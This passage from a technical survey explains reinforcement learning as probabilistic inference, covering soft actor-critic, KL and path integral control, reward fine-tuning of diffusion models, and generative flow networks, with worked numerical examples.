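For the risky action this gives −2.30, which is higher than −3. Levine explains the result by treating the agent as able to alter the dynamics, subject to a penalty. By the Gibbs variational principle, the second term on the right equals the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_q[V]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ over all distributions $q$ of the next state, where $p$ is the true distribution, so the penalty is exactly the KL term. Making the good state certain incurs a penalty of log 10 = 2.30, and an agent that could do this at that penalty would be right to. The backup is correct for problems in which the agent does set the transition probabilities, such as the KL control of Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference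 problem*. For other problems, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

Lowering β makes the problem worse. At β = 0.5 the posterior probability of the risky action is 0.98, and it goes to 1 as β goes to zero, because the soft average over next states approaches the value of the best one. The safe action is more probable only when β is above about 1.3. So with random transitions, the low-temperature limit of exact conditioning can be a policy that does not maximise expected reward.

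Random rewards have the same effect as random transitions. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, compares two actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Conditioning weights an action by the average of $\exp(R)$, where $R$ is the reward received, while entropy regularisation uses the exponential of the average $R$. If the actions give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, conditioning chooses the better action with probability 0.685 and entropy regularisation chooses it with probability 0.690. This gap is small, but it grows with the spread of outcomes relative to β, which is why it is so large for a ten-point gamble at β = 1. Tolpin also identifies the conditioning objective with the entropic risk measure, a standard tool for making an agent seek or avoid risk.

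Other kinds of inference are possible, such as finding the single most probable trajectory instead of averaging over all of them. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) compares the usual types and concludes that none corresponds exactly to planning when transitions are random.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is to keep the target and restrict the distributions that may approximate it. The approximating distribution must use the true starting state and the true transition probabilities, so only the policy can vary. Statisticians call this structured variational inference, which looks for the closest match to a distribution within a family with a chosen structure. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) had already treated stochastic control as minimising a reverse KL within a restricted family.

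Under this restriction the transition probabilities appear in both the agent's trajectory distribution $p_\pi$ and the target, so they cancel in the logarithm of the ratio. What remains is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\|p^*).$$

This is the single-choice identity again, now over trajectories, and nothing in it requires the transitions to be deterministic. Maximising the regularised reward and minimising the trajectory-level reverse KL still rank all policies in the same order. For the gamble, $\log Z$ is −2.591, and each row below satisfies the identity:

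| Policy | Chance of risky action | Expected reward | $J$ | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 | −3.000 | −3.693 | 1.102 |
| Best with fixed dynamics | 0.0025 | −3.015 | −3.691 | 1.099 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | −6.000 | −6.000 | 3.409 |
| Posterior's action probabilities | 0.668 | −7.006 | −7.064 | 4.472 |
| Always risky | 1 | −9.000 | −9.693 | 7.102 |

The smallest attainable divergence is about 1.10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), so no policy matches the target exactly. A policy that copies the target's action probabilities has a larger divergence from the target than one that chooses actions by coin toss. Whenever it takes the risky action, it has only a 10% chance of reaching the good state, whereas the target makes that outcome almost certain, and this mismatch alone adds 6.70 nats. The closest attainable policy avoids the risky action because no policy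 can make it lead to the good state as reliably as it does in the target.

The recursion changes in one place. The average over next states moves out of the logarithm:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The formula for $V$ is the same as before, and together the two equations are called the soft Bellman equations. They still give more weight to the agent's higher-value later actions, but they now average over random transitions using their actual probabilities. Levine derives them by starting at the last step, where each state involves a single choice and the earlier identity applies. The best achievable value there, $V$, becomes part of the reward for the step before, and the same argument is repeated back to the first step.

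Adding up these single-choice identities gives a second form of the objective. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that solves the soft Bellman equations. Then

$$J(\pi)=J(\pi^*)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\|p_{\pi^*}).$$

The target here is the trajectory distribution of $\pi^*$ under the real dynamics, which is reachable by construction. This target and $p^*$ therefore rank policies the same way, and the two divergences differ by 1.10 nats for every policy. This is possible because the agent can reach only some trajectory distributions; in a single unrestricted choice, the objective fixed its target uniquely. The reachable target can't be written down before solving the control problem, whereas $p^*$ follows directly from the reward.

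The cancellation depends on fixing the dynamics exactly. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses Levine's family and notes that a looser approximation, with a free factor for the dynamics, again favours high-value next states. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* also describes a different repair, an entropy correction from earlier work that turns the inference objective into plain expected reward. This correction removes the risk-seeking, but it also removes the target distribution over actions.

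### Soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic is the best-known algorithm built on the fixed-dynamics form. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Soft Actor-Critic* for continuous actions, such as a robot's joint torques. One neural network, the critic, estimates $Q$, and another, the actor, represents the policy, usually as a bell curve over actions whose centre and width depend on the state.

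Training alternates between updating the critic and updating the actor. The critic update moves $Q$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the average of $Q-\beta\log\pi$ over the current policy's actions. One randomly drawn next state is enough for each update, because its value is correct on average. The same method would give a biased estimate of the risk-seeking backup, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. The actor update reduces the reverse KL between the policy and the distribution proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$ in each state.

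The actor's update is the single-choice problem of the previous section with $Q$ as the reward. $Q$ depends on the policy's later behaviour, so the target shifts after every update and the critic has to re-estimate $Q$. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a later account of the method, proves that the idealised version with finitely many actions improves at each round and converges to the best policy in its class. The neural-network version has no such guarantee, but on simulated control benchmarks it roughly equalled other methods on the easier tasks and clearly beat them on the harder ones.

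Two practical choices weaken the connection to a fixed target distribution. First, the right β depends on the scale of the reward, so Haarnoja and colleagues adjust it automatically to keep the policy's average entropy above a set minimum. Because only the average is constrained, the policy can be less random in some states than in others. The target distribution changes as β is adjusted. Second, they evaluated a trained agent by having it take the mean action instead of sampling one. Only the sampled policy approximates the target, so they scored a different, deterministic policy.

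### Discounting

Levine treats discounting as a chance $1-\gamma$ that the run ends at each step, which makes even problems with deterministic transitions random. Suppose continuing is worth −5 and γ is 0.9. With fixed dynamics, the future contributes 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. Exact conditioning at β = 1 gives $\log(0.9e^{-5}+0.1)$ ≈ −2.24, because runs that end early avoid further losses and conditioning gives them more weight. A discount therefore generally breaks the exact match even in deterministic problems, and the familiar $\gamma V(s')$ belongs to the fixed-dynamics form.

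When the dynamics are fixed, the identity also holds for the discounted objective, provided entropy and reward are discounted in the same way. It is less clear what a particular algorithm optimises, and Haarnoja and colleagues warn that the exact objective is hard to write down when policy search uses a discount. One complication is that soft actor-critic samples its training states from a store of past experience, rather than in proportion to the discounted time the policy spends in them. This would not matter if the policy could be set separately in every state, but a network that shares parameters across states involves trade-offs between them, and the contents of the store determine how much weight each state gets.

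### What the entropy bonus costs in reward

At any positive β, the best policy for the regularised objective generally earns less than the best policy for reward alone. In the gamble the loss is only 0.015. The loss is larger for the workshop machine from the first section, where always running fast returns 7.14. With an entropy bonus at β = 1, the best policy runs fast only 57% of the time when the machine is up, and returns 6.38. At β = 0.1 it runs fast 98.6% of the time and returns 7.12. As β goes to zero, the fixed-dynamics optimum approaches the reward optimum, unlike the posterior policy in the gamble.

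There is a choice to make only when the machine is up, so a KL penalty to a uniform reference gives a different answer from the entropy bonus. With the KL penalty at β = 1, the policy chooses fast 62% of the time.

Tolpin gives a sharper example, in which one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the other earns nothing but returns the agent to the same choice half the time. With an entropy bonus at β = 1, the best policy takes the rewarding action with probability 0.55. Tolpin's alternative samples a deterministic policy with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return, which gives the rewarding action a probability of 0.73. Tolpin attributes the difference to how often the action is sampled. A sampled deterministic policy repeats its choice on every visit, while an entropy-regularised policy samples a new action each time and so has another chance at the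 reward.

That accounts for only part of the gap. With a KL penalty to a uniform reference, the agent also draws a new action each time, but it takes the rewarding action with probability 0.65. The remaining drop, from 0.65 to 0.55, comes from the entropy bonus, which adds reward for every extra visit to a state with two options. When the agent can influence how long a task lasts, an entropy bonus therefore partly rewards it for not finishing.

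### Not knowing the environment

All of this assumes that the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, or has good estimates of them. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that reinforcement learning is the problem of acting well before one knows them, and that the inference framework leaves this out. The framework's "posterior probability of optimality" is a rescaled exponential of reward, which has no particular relation to the probability that an action is best given the data so far.

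Their simplest example has $N$ actions. The first gives a reward of 1, the second always gives either +2 or −2, and the rest give slightly less than 1. The agent does not know whether the second action gives +2 or −2, and both are equally likely. The sensible plan is to try that action once and then either keep it or drop it, which loses 1.5 on average compared with knowing from the start. Soft Q-learning, a method based on the soft Bellman equations, values the unknown action only at its expected reward of 0. With 100 actions and β = 0.1, it tries that action about once in two million attempts. Raising β only makes the choice more random, so even at the best setting the loss grows in proportion to $N$.

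The same failure appeared in a harder test, DeepSea, a grid in which the agent reaches the only reward by moving right at every step, with a small penalty each time. Learning time for soft Q-learning grew steeply with grid size. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible environment from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for it, scaled well. The pattern held when O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced tables of values with neural networks.

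Their repair, K-learning, uses a formula close to the one that caused harmful optimism in the gamble. It averages the exponential of an action's value over the agent's beliefs about that value, rather than exponentiating the average. At β = 0.1 the unknown action then scores 1.93, well above 1, and K-learning chooses it first with probability 0.99. The optimism is useful here because an action that turns out to give +2 will give +2 every time, unlike a lucky draw from known odds, so finding out is worth the risk. In practice, K-learning adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent revisits a state and action, and changes β on a schedule.

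The objection does not affect the identity, which concerns a given environment, but it does count against the claim that the entropy term supplies a natural exploration strategy. O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that standard methods can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and they leave open how well K-learning would scale to large problems.

### Robustness to changed rewards and dynamics

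A policy that spreads probability over several good actions should lose less reward if one of them stops working. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) formalise this intuition with two theorems, one for changes in the reward and a weaker one for changes in the dynamics.

For rewards, an adversary may lower the reward $r$ to some $\tilde r$ within a budget. In a single choice, the budget limits the sum of $\exp(r(a)-\tilde r(a))$ over the actions, so a large cut to one action's reward uses up much of it. The theorem is that, for every policy, the lowest average reward the adversary can cause equals the entropy-regularised objective, up to a constant set by the budget.

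In their example, two options have rewards 2 and 1. If the adversary's limit is 2, just enough to include the unchanged rewards, a policy's worst-case reward is exactly its expected reward minus its KL from the uniform policy. Always taking the first option earns 2 if the rewards don't change and 1.31 at worst. The soft policy at β = 1 earns 1.73 if they don't change and 1.62 at worst. The entropy bonus lowers the reward when nothing changes but raises the worst case, and β determines by how much. In problems with several steps, the adversary's limit depends on which states the policy visits, so different policies face different sets of changes and the guarantee is harder to interpret.

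The result for changed dynamics is a lower bound, and it requires a different reward. To guard a positive reward $r$ against such changes over $T$ steps, the agent has to train on $\frac{1}{T}\log r$ plus the entropy of the next state. Computing that entropy requires knowing the dynamics, unless transitions are equally random from every state. Running a maximum-entropy method on the original reward gives no guarantee for that reward under changed dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine also note that their set of allowed changes differs from the sets normally used in robust control.

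Their experiments suggest that some robustness appears anyway. In a task where a robot inserts a peg in a hole, they searched for the most damaging displacement of the hole. The standard and maximum-entropy policies both almost always succeeded when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and at larger displacements neither did. In another test they moved a puck partway through an episode, and only the agent with the largest entropy weight coped with large shifts. Haarnoja and colleagues had seen something similar with a four-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours and could then handle slopes, wooden blocks and steps. They credit the entropy term, though they did not run the same test on a robot trained without it.

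### When the target is the wrong one

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, describe tasks in which the entropy term leads the agent to prefer failure. In their toy example, every action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, where the agent earns 1 if its next action is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. A positive first action leads to a bad state, where every action earns −1. The best plan is to enter the good state and then choose an action within 0.1 of zero.

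At β = 1, the maximum-entropy optimum enters the bad state about 58% of the time. Only a tenth of the actions in the good state succeed, so its successes have a weight of 0.1 × $e$ = 0.27, compared with 1 × $e^{-1}$ = 0.37 for the bad state, where all actions count. When Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on the task, its bell-shaped policy could centre on only one half, and it centred on the wrong one. PPO, which they ran as a comparison without entropy maximisation, learned the right half.

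The transitions in this example are deterministic, so an unrestricted policy would match the target exactly. The problem is the target, which favours having many ways to act as well as having good ones. Eysenbach and Levine's adversary leads to the same preference, because it can cut the reward on a narrow band of actions using little of its budget. Whether this preference is a fault depends on whether anything could make those actions worse after training. If the task demands precision and doesn't change, guarding against such a change has no benefit.

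A smaller β fixes the toy example. If we ignore the discount of 0.99, the agent prefers the good state once β falls below 0.87, and at β = 0.5 it enters that state about 85% of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that for a given β, one can insert extra states into any problem with continuous actions so that the maximum-entropy optimum becomes as bad as the worst policy, while the best policy for reward alone stays the same. No single β is therefore safe for every problem. How often real tasks have this structure is an empirical question.

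They compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six simulated control tasks:

| Task | Better method |
|---|---|
| Steering a vehicle along a path at high speed | PPO |
| Flying a quadrotor along a path | PPO |
| Walking with a four-legged robot (Opencat) | PPO |
| Balancing a two-link arm (Acrobot) | Soft actor-critic |
| Getting round a wall to a goal (Obstacle2D) | Soft actor-critic |
| Hopping on one leg (Hopper) | Soft actor-critic |

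The two methods differ in much besides entropy, so these results alone don't show what caused the failures. In a second experiment, which isolates the cause better, Zhang and colleagues trained an additional critic without the entropy term and had soft actor-critic rely on it wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. This mostly corrected the behaviour on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. They present the change as a diagnosis rather than a practical algorithm, since comparing the critics across all actions is unrealistic when there are many dimensions.

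On the other three tasks, the same distortion helped. Partway through training on Hopper, the entropy term favoured a risky forward lean that the plain critic rated below a stable pose, and the lean made higher rewards possible later. This benefit applies only during training. An agent that has already found the precise manoeuvre does not earn more reward by continuing to match a distribution that includes imprecise ones.

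## KL control: agents that choose transition probabilities directly

In the gamble of the previous section, no policy could match the target, because the target altered odds that belonged to the environment. KL control hands those odds to the agent. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, introduced a class of problems in which the agent picks no action at all. In each state $s$ it picks the distribution of the next state, $u(s'|s)$. The passive dynamics $p(s'|s)$ describe what happens if the agent does nothing, for instance a random walk on a grid, and they play the part of the reference policy. At each step the agent pays

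$$c(s)+\mathrm{KL}(u(\cdot|s)\,\|\,p(\cdot|s)),$$

where $c(s)$ is a state cost (control theorists minimise costs, which are negative rewards). The weight β on the KL term is 1 here, and any other weight amounts to dividing the state costs by β. A transition that never happens under the passive dynamics costs infinitely much, so the agent cannot walk through walls or jump straight to a goal.

### A linear Bellman equation

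Let $v(s)$ be the lowest expected total cost from $s$ until the run reaches a terminal state. It satisfies

$$v(s)=c(s)+\min_u\left\{\mathrm{KL}(u\|p)+\mathbb{E}_{u}[v(s')]\right\}.$$

Now substitute $z(s)=\exp(-v(s))$, a quantity that Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, calls desirability. Both terms in the braces then fit under one logarithm:

$$-\log z(s)=c(s)+\min_u\sum_{s'}u(s'|s)\log\frac{u(s'|s)}{p(s'|s)\,z(s')}.$$

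This is the single choice with a KL penalty again, with $-v(s')$ as the reward. The denominators add up to $G(s)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|s)z(s')$, so the minimum is $-\log G(s)$, and the agent attains it with

$$u^*(s'|s)=\frac{p(s'|s)\,z(s')}{G(s)}.$$

Putting the minimum back and exponentiating both sides gives

$$z(s)=\exp(-c(s))\sum_{s'}p(s'|s)\,z(s').$$

The equation no longer contains a minimisation and is linear in $z$, with $z=\exp(-c)$ at terminal states. The whole problem can therefore be solved as a single system of linear equations, with one unknown per non-terminal state. By contrast, policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary decision problems, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

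Suppose the passive dynamics lead from a fork to a goal with cost 0 or a pit with cost 2, each with probability 0.5. The fork itself has cost 0. The desirabilities of the goal and the pit are 1 and $e^{-2}=0.135$, so $z$ at the fork is their average, 0.568, and $v$ is 0.566. The agent reaches the goal with probability 0.5/0.568 = 0.88. Its total expected cost of 0.566 is made up of 0.238 from the chance of still landing in the pit and 0.328 from the KL cost of steering. The total would be 1 if the agent followed the passive dynamics, and log 2 = 0.693 if it made the goal certain.

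### The whole path matches the target

Using the linear equation, one can also write the optimal transition as $u^*(s'|s)=\exp(-c(s))\,p(s'|s)\,z(s')/z(s)$. Multiply these along a path and every intermediate $z$ cancels, because it appears once above the line and once below. What remains is

$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{z(s_0)}\,\exp\Big(-\sum_t c(s_t)\Big)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t),$$

the passive path distribution tilted by total cost, with $Z=z(s_0)$. To check this, put one more step in front of the fork. From the start, the passive dynamics lead to the fork or to a shelter with cost 0.5, again with even odds. The agent goes to the fork with probability 0.483 and from there to the goal with probability 0.881, so it takes this route with probability 0.426. Tilting the three complete paths directly gives the same figure.

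Kappen and colleagues derived this distribution without using the Bellman equation. They observed that any controller's total cost is the KL divergence of its path distribution from $p^*$, minus $\log Z$. This is the trajectory identity of the previous section, but here the agent can reduce the divergence to zero even though transitions stay random. In the gamble, an agent that could choose the outcome probabilities would remove the divergence of 1.10 that remained with fixed dynamics.

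*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) places both kinds of agent in one family by weighting changes to the policy and changes to the transitions separately. Equal weights produce the linear equation. An infinite weight on changes to the transitions fixes the dynamics. When transitions are random, any unequal weights make the equation nonlinear. The paper also points out that, for an agent with fixed dynamics, minimising forward KL to $p^*$ instead of reverse KL gives the posterior's risk-seeking action probabilities. A KL controller doesn't face this choice because it can reach $p^*$, where both divergences are zero.

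The result fails under discounting here too. With a discount factor $\gamma$, Todorov's equation contains $z(s')^\gamma$ instead of $z(s')$, so the equation is no longer linear and the intermediate factors along a path no longer cancel. The optimal paths therefore do not follow the tilted passive distribution. Todorov found that the iterative solution still converged quickly.

### What linearity makes easier

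An agent can learn $z$ from transitions sampled from the passive dynamics. After each one, it moves its estimate of $z(s)$ a little towards $\exp(-c(s))z(s')$. One sampled next state is enough for each update because the equation averages $z$ itself, and the logarithm is taken only afterwards. Todorov named this Z-learning and compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that has to learn a value for every action in every state. The two did equally well on a small grid, and Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one. But an agent that gathers data under any other behaviour has to reweight it, which requires a model of the passive dynamics.

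Solutions can also be added. Suppose there are two doors, and someone has already computed $z$ for a run that must leave by the first and for one that must leave by the second. If the run may leave by either door, and the costs along the way are the same in all three problems, the new $z$ is the sum of the two. The new optimal controller is a mixture of the old ones, weighted in each state by their desirabilities.

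A linear equation can still be very large. Kappen and colleagues built a hunting game in which a hunter alone can catch a hare worth 2, and two hunters together can catch a stag worth 10. The researchers solved the game exactly for two hunters on a 25-cell grid. The hunters cooperated at β = 0.1, but at β = 10 they went for hares because heading for the stag meant departing too far from a random walk. With ten hunters on 400 cells, the equation has one unknown for each of the $400^{10}$ joint positions, so the researchers used belief propagation, an approximate method for computing probabilities in large networks. It often produced sensible plans, but it needed more iterations as β fell and sometimes failed to converge.

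### Path integral control

The continuous-time version came first. Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, considered a system that drifts, receives random kicks and responds to a push $u$. In a slightly more general form,

$$dx=f(x,t)\,dt+B(x,t)\,(u\,dt+d\xi),$$

where $f$ is the drift, $B$ describes how pushes and kicks enter, and the kicks $d\xi$ have covariance $\nu\,dt$. The controller pays a state cost plus an effort cost of $\tfrac12u^\top Ru$ per unit of time.

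Over a short step $dt$, the next state follows a narrow bell curve, and the push only shifts its centre. The KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted curves is $\tfrac12u^\top\nu^{-1}u\,dt$. The effort cost is therefore β times a KL divergence exactly when

$$R=\beta\,\nu^{-1}.$$

The agent has less freedom than before, because it can shift the bell curve but not reshape it. In the limit of short steps, shifting is enough, because multiplying a very narrow bell curve by a smooth $z$ also just shifts it.

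With this condition, the same substitution turns the continuous-time Bellman equation into a linear one, whose solution is an average over uncontrolled runs:

$$\exp(-v(x,t)/\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{passive}}\left[\exp(-S/\beta)\right],$$

where $S$ is a run's total state cost from time $t$ on, including any cost at the end. This average over paths gives path integral control its name. To find the best push, simulate many uncontrolled runs from the present state, weight each by $\exp(-S/\beta)$, and average their first random kicks.

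The sampling can be very inaccurate when good runs are rare. Kappen tested it on a particle that had to pass through one of two gaps in a barrier. With 100,000 uncontrolled runs, the error in $v$ was as large as 6 at some starting points. Steering the runs along the best noise-free paths, and adjusting the weights to correct for the steering, reduced the largest error to about 0.1 with only 100 runs.

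In a second example, the gaps were narrow and equally far to either side. The optimal controller steered towards the middle until shortly before the barrier and only then aimed for one gap, because noise could still push the particle towards either. Without noise, the optimal controller would have picked a side immediately. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces how roboticists later applied the method to policy learning and to replanning at every time step.

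### Which problems fit

Control and noise must act through the same channels, so that both can cause the same transitions. A gust of wind can push a car directly sideways, which its engine and steering cannot do, so a car in a crosswind falls outside this class of problems. Todorov considers this requirement a more serious limitation than the KL cost. A mass pushed by a noisy force fits, because noise and control both affect its position only through its velocity. Random jolts directly to its position would violate the requirement.

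The noise also determines the cost of control. Because $R=\beta\nu^{-1}$, halving the noise variance in some direction doubles the cost of pushing in it. Real machines need not behave like this, since a precise motor can have a low control cost. With a single control, any effort cost is compatible with any noise level, but their product determines β, which the designer was free to set in earlier sections. With several controls, the matrix $R$ has to be proportional to the inverse of the noise matrix. *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) still introduces this condition as a simplifying assumption. Raising the state costs can compensate for a mismatch in overall scale, but not for a mismatch between directions. Without noise, the passive dynamics allow only one next state, so the agent can't control anything.

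Reweighting a random walk on a graph meets the assumptions exactly, as the hunting game did by design. Finding shortest paths meets them in the limit as the cost per step grows. The KL cost then becomes negligible by comparison, and $v$ divided by the cost per step approaches the length of the shortest path. Todorov used this method to find distances to a chosen destination in a network of 190,914 internet routers. After rounding down, all the distances were correct, and the method was about five times faster than dynamic programming.

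For an ordinary decision problem with a list of actions, Todorov looks for passive dynamics and state costs under which each real action has its real cost, solves that problem, and then replaces each optimal transition with the nearest real action. On a machine-repair task with 100 levels of wear and ten levels of repair, the resulting policy was 0.9% worse than the optimum, while a random policy was 64% worse. The method has no general error bounds and calls for some caution, because the substitute agent can choose transition probabilities that no real action produces, which made its costs lower than the true ones in an earlier grid example. Robot movement also needs approximation. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen, 2014) represents the robot's continuous state by a few discrete hidden states and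 solves the KL control problem there. The exact version of this method works only for low-dimensional systems.

### Fine-tuning image generators

Diffusion and flow models produce an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. A random sampler also adds a little fresh noise at each step. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes such a model by adding a control through the same channel as this fresh noise, aiming to generate images $x$ with probability proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\exp(r(x))$. This is the kind of target that a KL penalty sets for language models. The pretrained sampler supplies the passive dynamics, and the reward depends on the final image. The assumptions that are awkward for robots hold here by construction, because the designer sets both the noise and the penalty on control effort.

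The agent controls every transition but not the starting noise, which biases the result. In the fork example, suppose half the runs start on the left, where the passive chance of reaching the goal is 0.9, and half on the right, where it is 0.1. The overall passive chance is still 0.5, so the tilted distribution gives the goal 0.88. The optimal controller raises the two chances to 0.985 and 0.451, which average 0.72. It matches the target separately for each start but can't make the better start more common. If the start determined the outcome, as in a noiseless sampler, fine-tuning would change nothing.

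Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias with a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds so much noise early on that the finished image is independent of the starting noise. They prove that fine-tuning with this schedule reaches the tilted distribution, and that the tuned model can then generate images with any schedule, including a noiseless one. In practice the early noise is inconveniently large, and *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) reports having to clip it. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes another way to remove the bias, by optimising the starting distribution as well.

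Even without the bias, penalising whole paths differs slightly from penalising finished images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that the path KL is an upper bound on the KL between the image distributions. The gap measures how much the model has changed the distribution of paths leading to a given image. It is zero at the optimum, because the ideal fine-tuned process changes which images are likely but not how noise relates to a given image, as Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues show in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026). Away from the optimum, the gap varies between models, so the two objectives share a best model but can rank the others differently. If a network is too limited to reach the optimum, the best model it can represent may depend on which objective is used.

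Bergmeister and colleagues use the unchanged noising process to train efficiently. They generate an image, score it, add noise as in pretraining and correct the model's prediction according to the reward. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5M, this reached the peak reward of Flow-GRPO, an earlier method, in up to 50 times fewer training steps. To gain this efficiency, they drop the term for the accumulated control cost, so the method generally settles near the tilted distribution rather than on it. The learned and tilted distributions nearly match when the reward is weak, and match exactly if the pretrained distribution is a bell curve and the reward is linear.

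## Building objects with probability proportional to reward: generative flow networks

In the image generators of the previous section, many noise paths can lead to the same image. Similarly, an agent that can add parts in different orders, such as chemical fragments to a molecule, can build the same object in many ways. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced generative flow networks (GFlowNets) for such problems. A GFlowNet learns to build objects step by step so that each finished object $x$ appears with probability $R(x)/Z$, where $R(x)$ is the object's reward, which must be positive, and $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all objects.

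Their main application was drug design, where chemists test molecules in batches and the reward comes from a rough prediction of how well a molecule binds to a protein. Because the prediction may be wrong, a varied batch is safer than a hundred near-copies of the top-scoring molecule.

With $r=\log R$, $\exp(r/\beta)$ equals $R^{1/\beta}$, so this target is the case β = 1, and lowering β increases the exponent. The exponent matters because poor objects can far outnumber good ones. Suppose one excellent molecule has a reward of 1 and a million poor ones have a reward of 0.01 each. Sampling in proportion to reward produces the excellent molecule about once in 10,000 attempts, while sampling in proportion to the fourth power of reward (β = 1/4) produces it 99% of the time.

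### Flows and trajectory balance

If there is only one red bead available for the bag of two beads from the first section, the agent can add red then blue, blue then red, or blue then blue. The finished bag is either mixed or all blue. Both bags have a reward of 1, so each should appear half the time.

Now imagine water that enters at the empty bag and leaves at the finished ones, in amounts equal to their rewards. The flow $F(s)$ is the amount that passes through a partial or finished object $s$, and $F(s\to s')$ is the amount that takes the step from $s$ to $s'$. At every partial object, inflow equals outflow. The flow determines two policies:

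$$P_F(s'|s)=\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s)},\qquad P_B(s|s')=\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s')}.$$

The forward policy $P_F$ is the agent's policy, and it takes each step with probability proportional to the flow along that step. The backward policy $P_B$ takes objects apart. It moves to each predecessor with probability proportional to the inflow from that predecessor.

Suppose half of the mixed bag's water arrives by each route. Then 0.5 units pass through the bag with one red bead and 1.5 through the bag with one blue bead. The agent therefore adds a red bead first with probability ¼, and after a blue bead it adds a red one with probability ⅓. It makes the mixed bag with probability ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½, as intended.

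Bengio and colleagues trained a network to estimate the flow along each step, by penalising differences between inflow and outflow. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, instead used a condition on whole trajectories:

$$Z\prod_t P_F(s_{t+1}|s_t)=R(x)\prod_t P_B(s_t|s_{t+1}).$$

For blue then red, both sides equal ½, since 2 × ¾ × ⅓ = 1 × ½ × 1. If the condition holds for every trajectory, summing it over all paths to $x$ gives $Z\,P(x)=R(x)$, because the backward probabilities of those paths sum to one. The trajectory balance loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides. Training adjusts the forward policy and an estimate of $Z$. The backward policy can also be learned, or fixed, for example by giving every predecessor the same probability.

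### Objects with more paths come up too often

Maximum-entropy control seems to offer a simpler method. With deterministic transitions, its optimal policy gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward divided by β. So one could set β = 1 and give a reward of $\log R(x)$ when the object is finished and zero before that.

In the bead example, every trajectory then has a reward of log 1 = 0, so all three have probability ⅓. Two of them end in the mixed bag, so it appears with probability ⅔ and the blue bag with probability ⅓. The agent has exactly matched its target, which is a distribution over trajectories rather than bags.

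Bengio and colleagues proved that if $n(x)$ paths lead to $x$, the agent produces $x$ with probability proportional to $n(x)R(x)$. If an agent can add distinct parts in any order, an object with ten parts has 10! paths and one with five has 5!, so the agent produces the larger object 30,240 times as often, even when both have the same reward.

With a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus, each path's weight includes its probability under the reference policy. Adding up the paths to $x$ therefore gives the reference's probability of making $x$, times $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$. A reference that chooses evenly among the available colours makes the mixed bag ¾ of the time, and with equal rewards the optimal policy does the same. This target is sensible for someone who wants to stay close to the reference, but it is still not proportional to reward.

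The problem disappears when every object has the same number of paths $n(x)$, because $n(x)$ then cancels. In the simplest case, text is generated by appending one token at a time. Every partial string then has exactly one predecessor, so only one path leads to each finished string, and the backward policy assigns probability 1 to each predecessor. This assumes that the object is the whole string. If the object is only the final answer to a question, many responses can reach it, and the number of paths matters again.

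*TMPO* adapts trajectory balance to image generation but drops the backward policy from the loss it uses in practice. Its target is therefore a distribution over denoising trajectories, and the resulting distribution over images still depends on how many trajectories lead to each image.

### Correcting the reward

Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that a change to the reward removes the bias. Choose any fixed backward policy and add $\log P_B(s_t|s_{t+1})$ to the reward for each building step. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, extended the result to any β and showed that only the total along each trajectory matters:

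$$\sum_t r(s_t,s_{t+1})=r(x)+\beta\sum_t\log P_B(s_t|s_{t+1}).$$

The proof takes two steps. Dividing this total by β and exponentiating gives the optimal probability of a trajectory τ that ends in $x$:

$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp(r(x)/\beta)\prod_t P_B(s_t|s_{t+1}).$$

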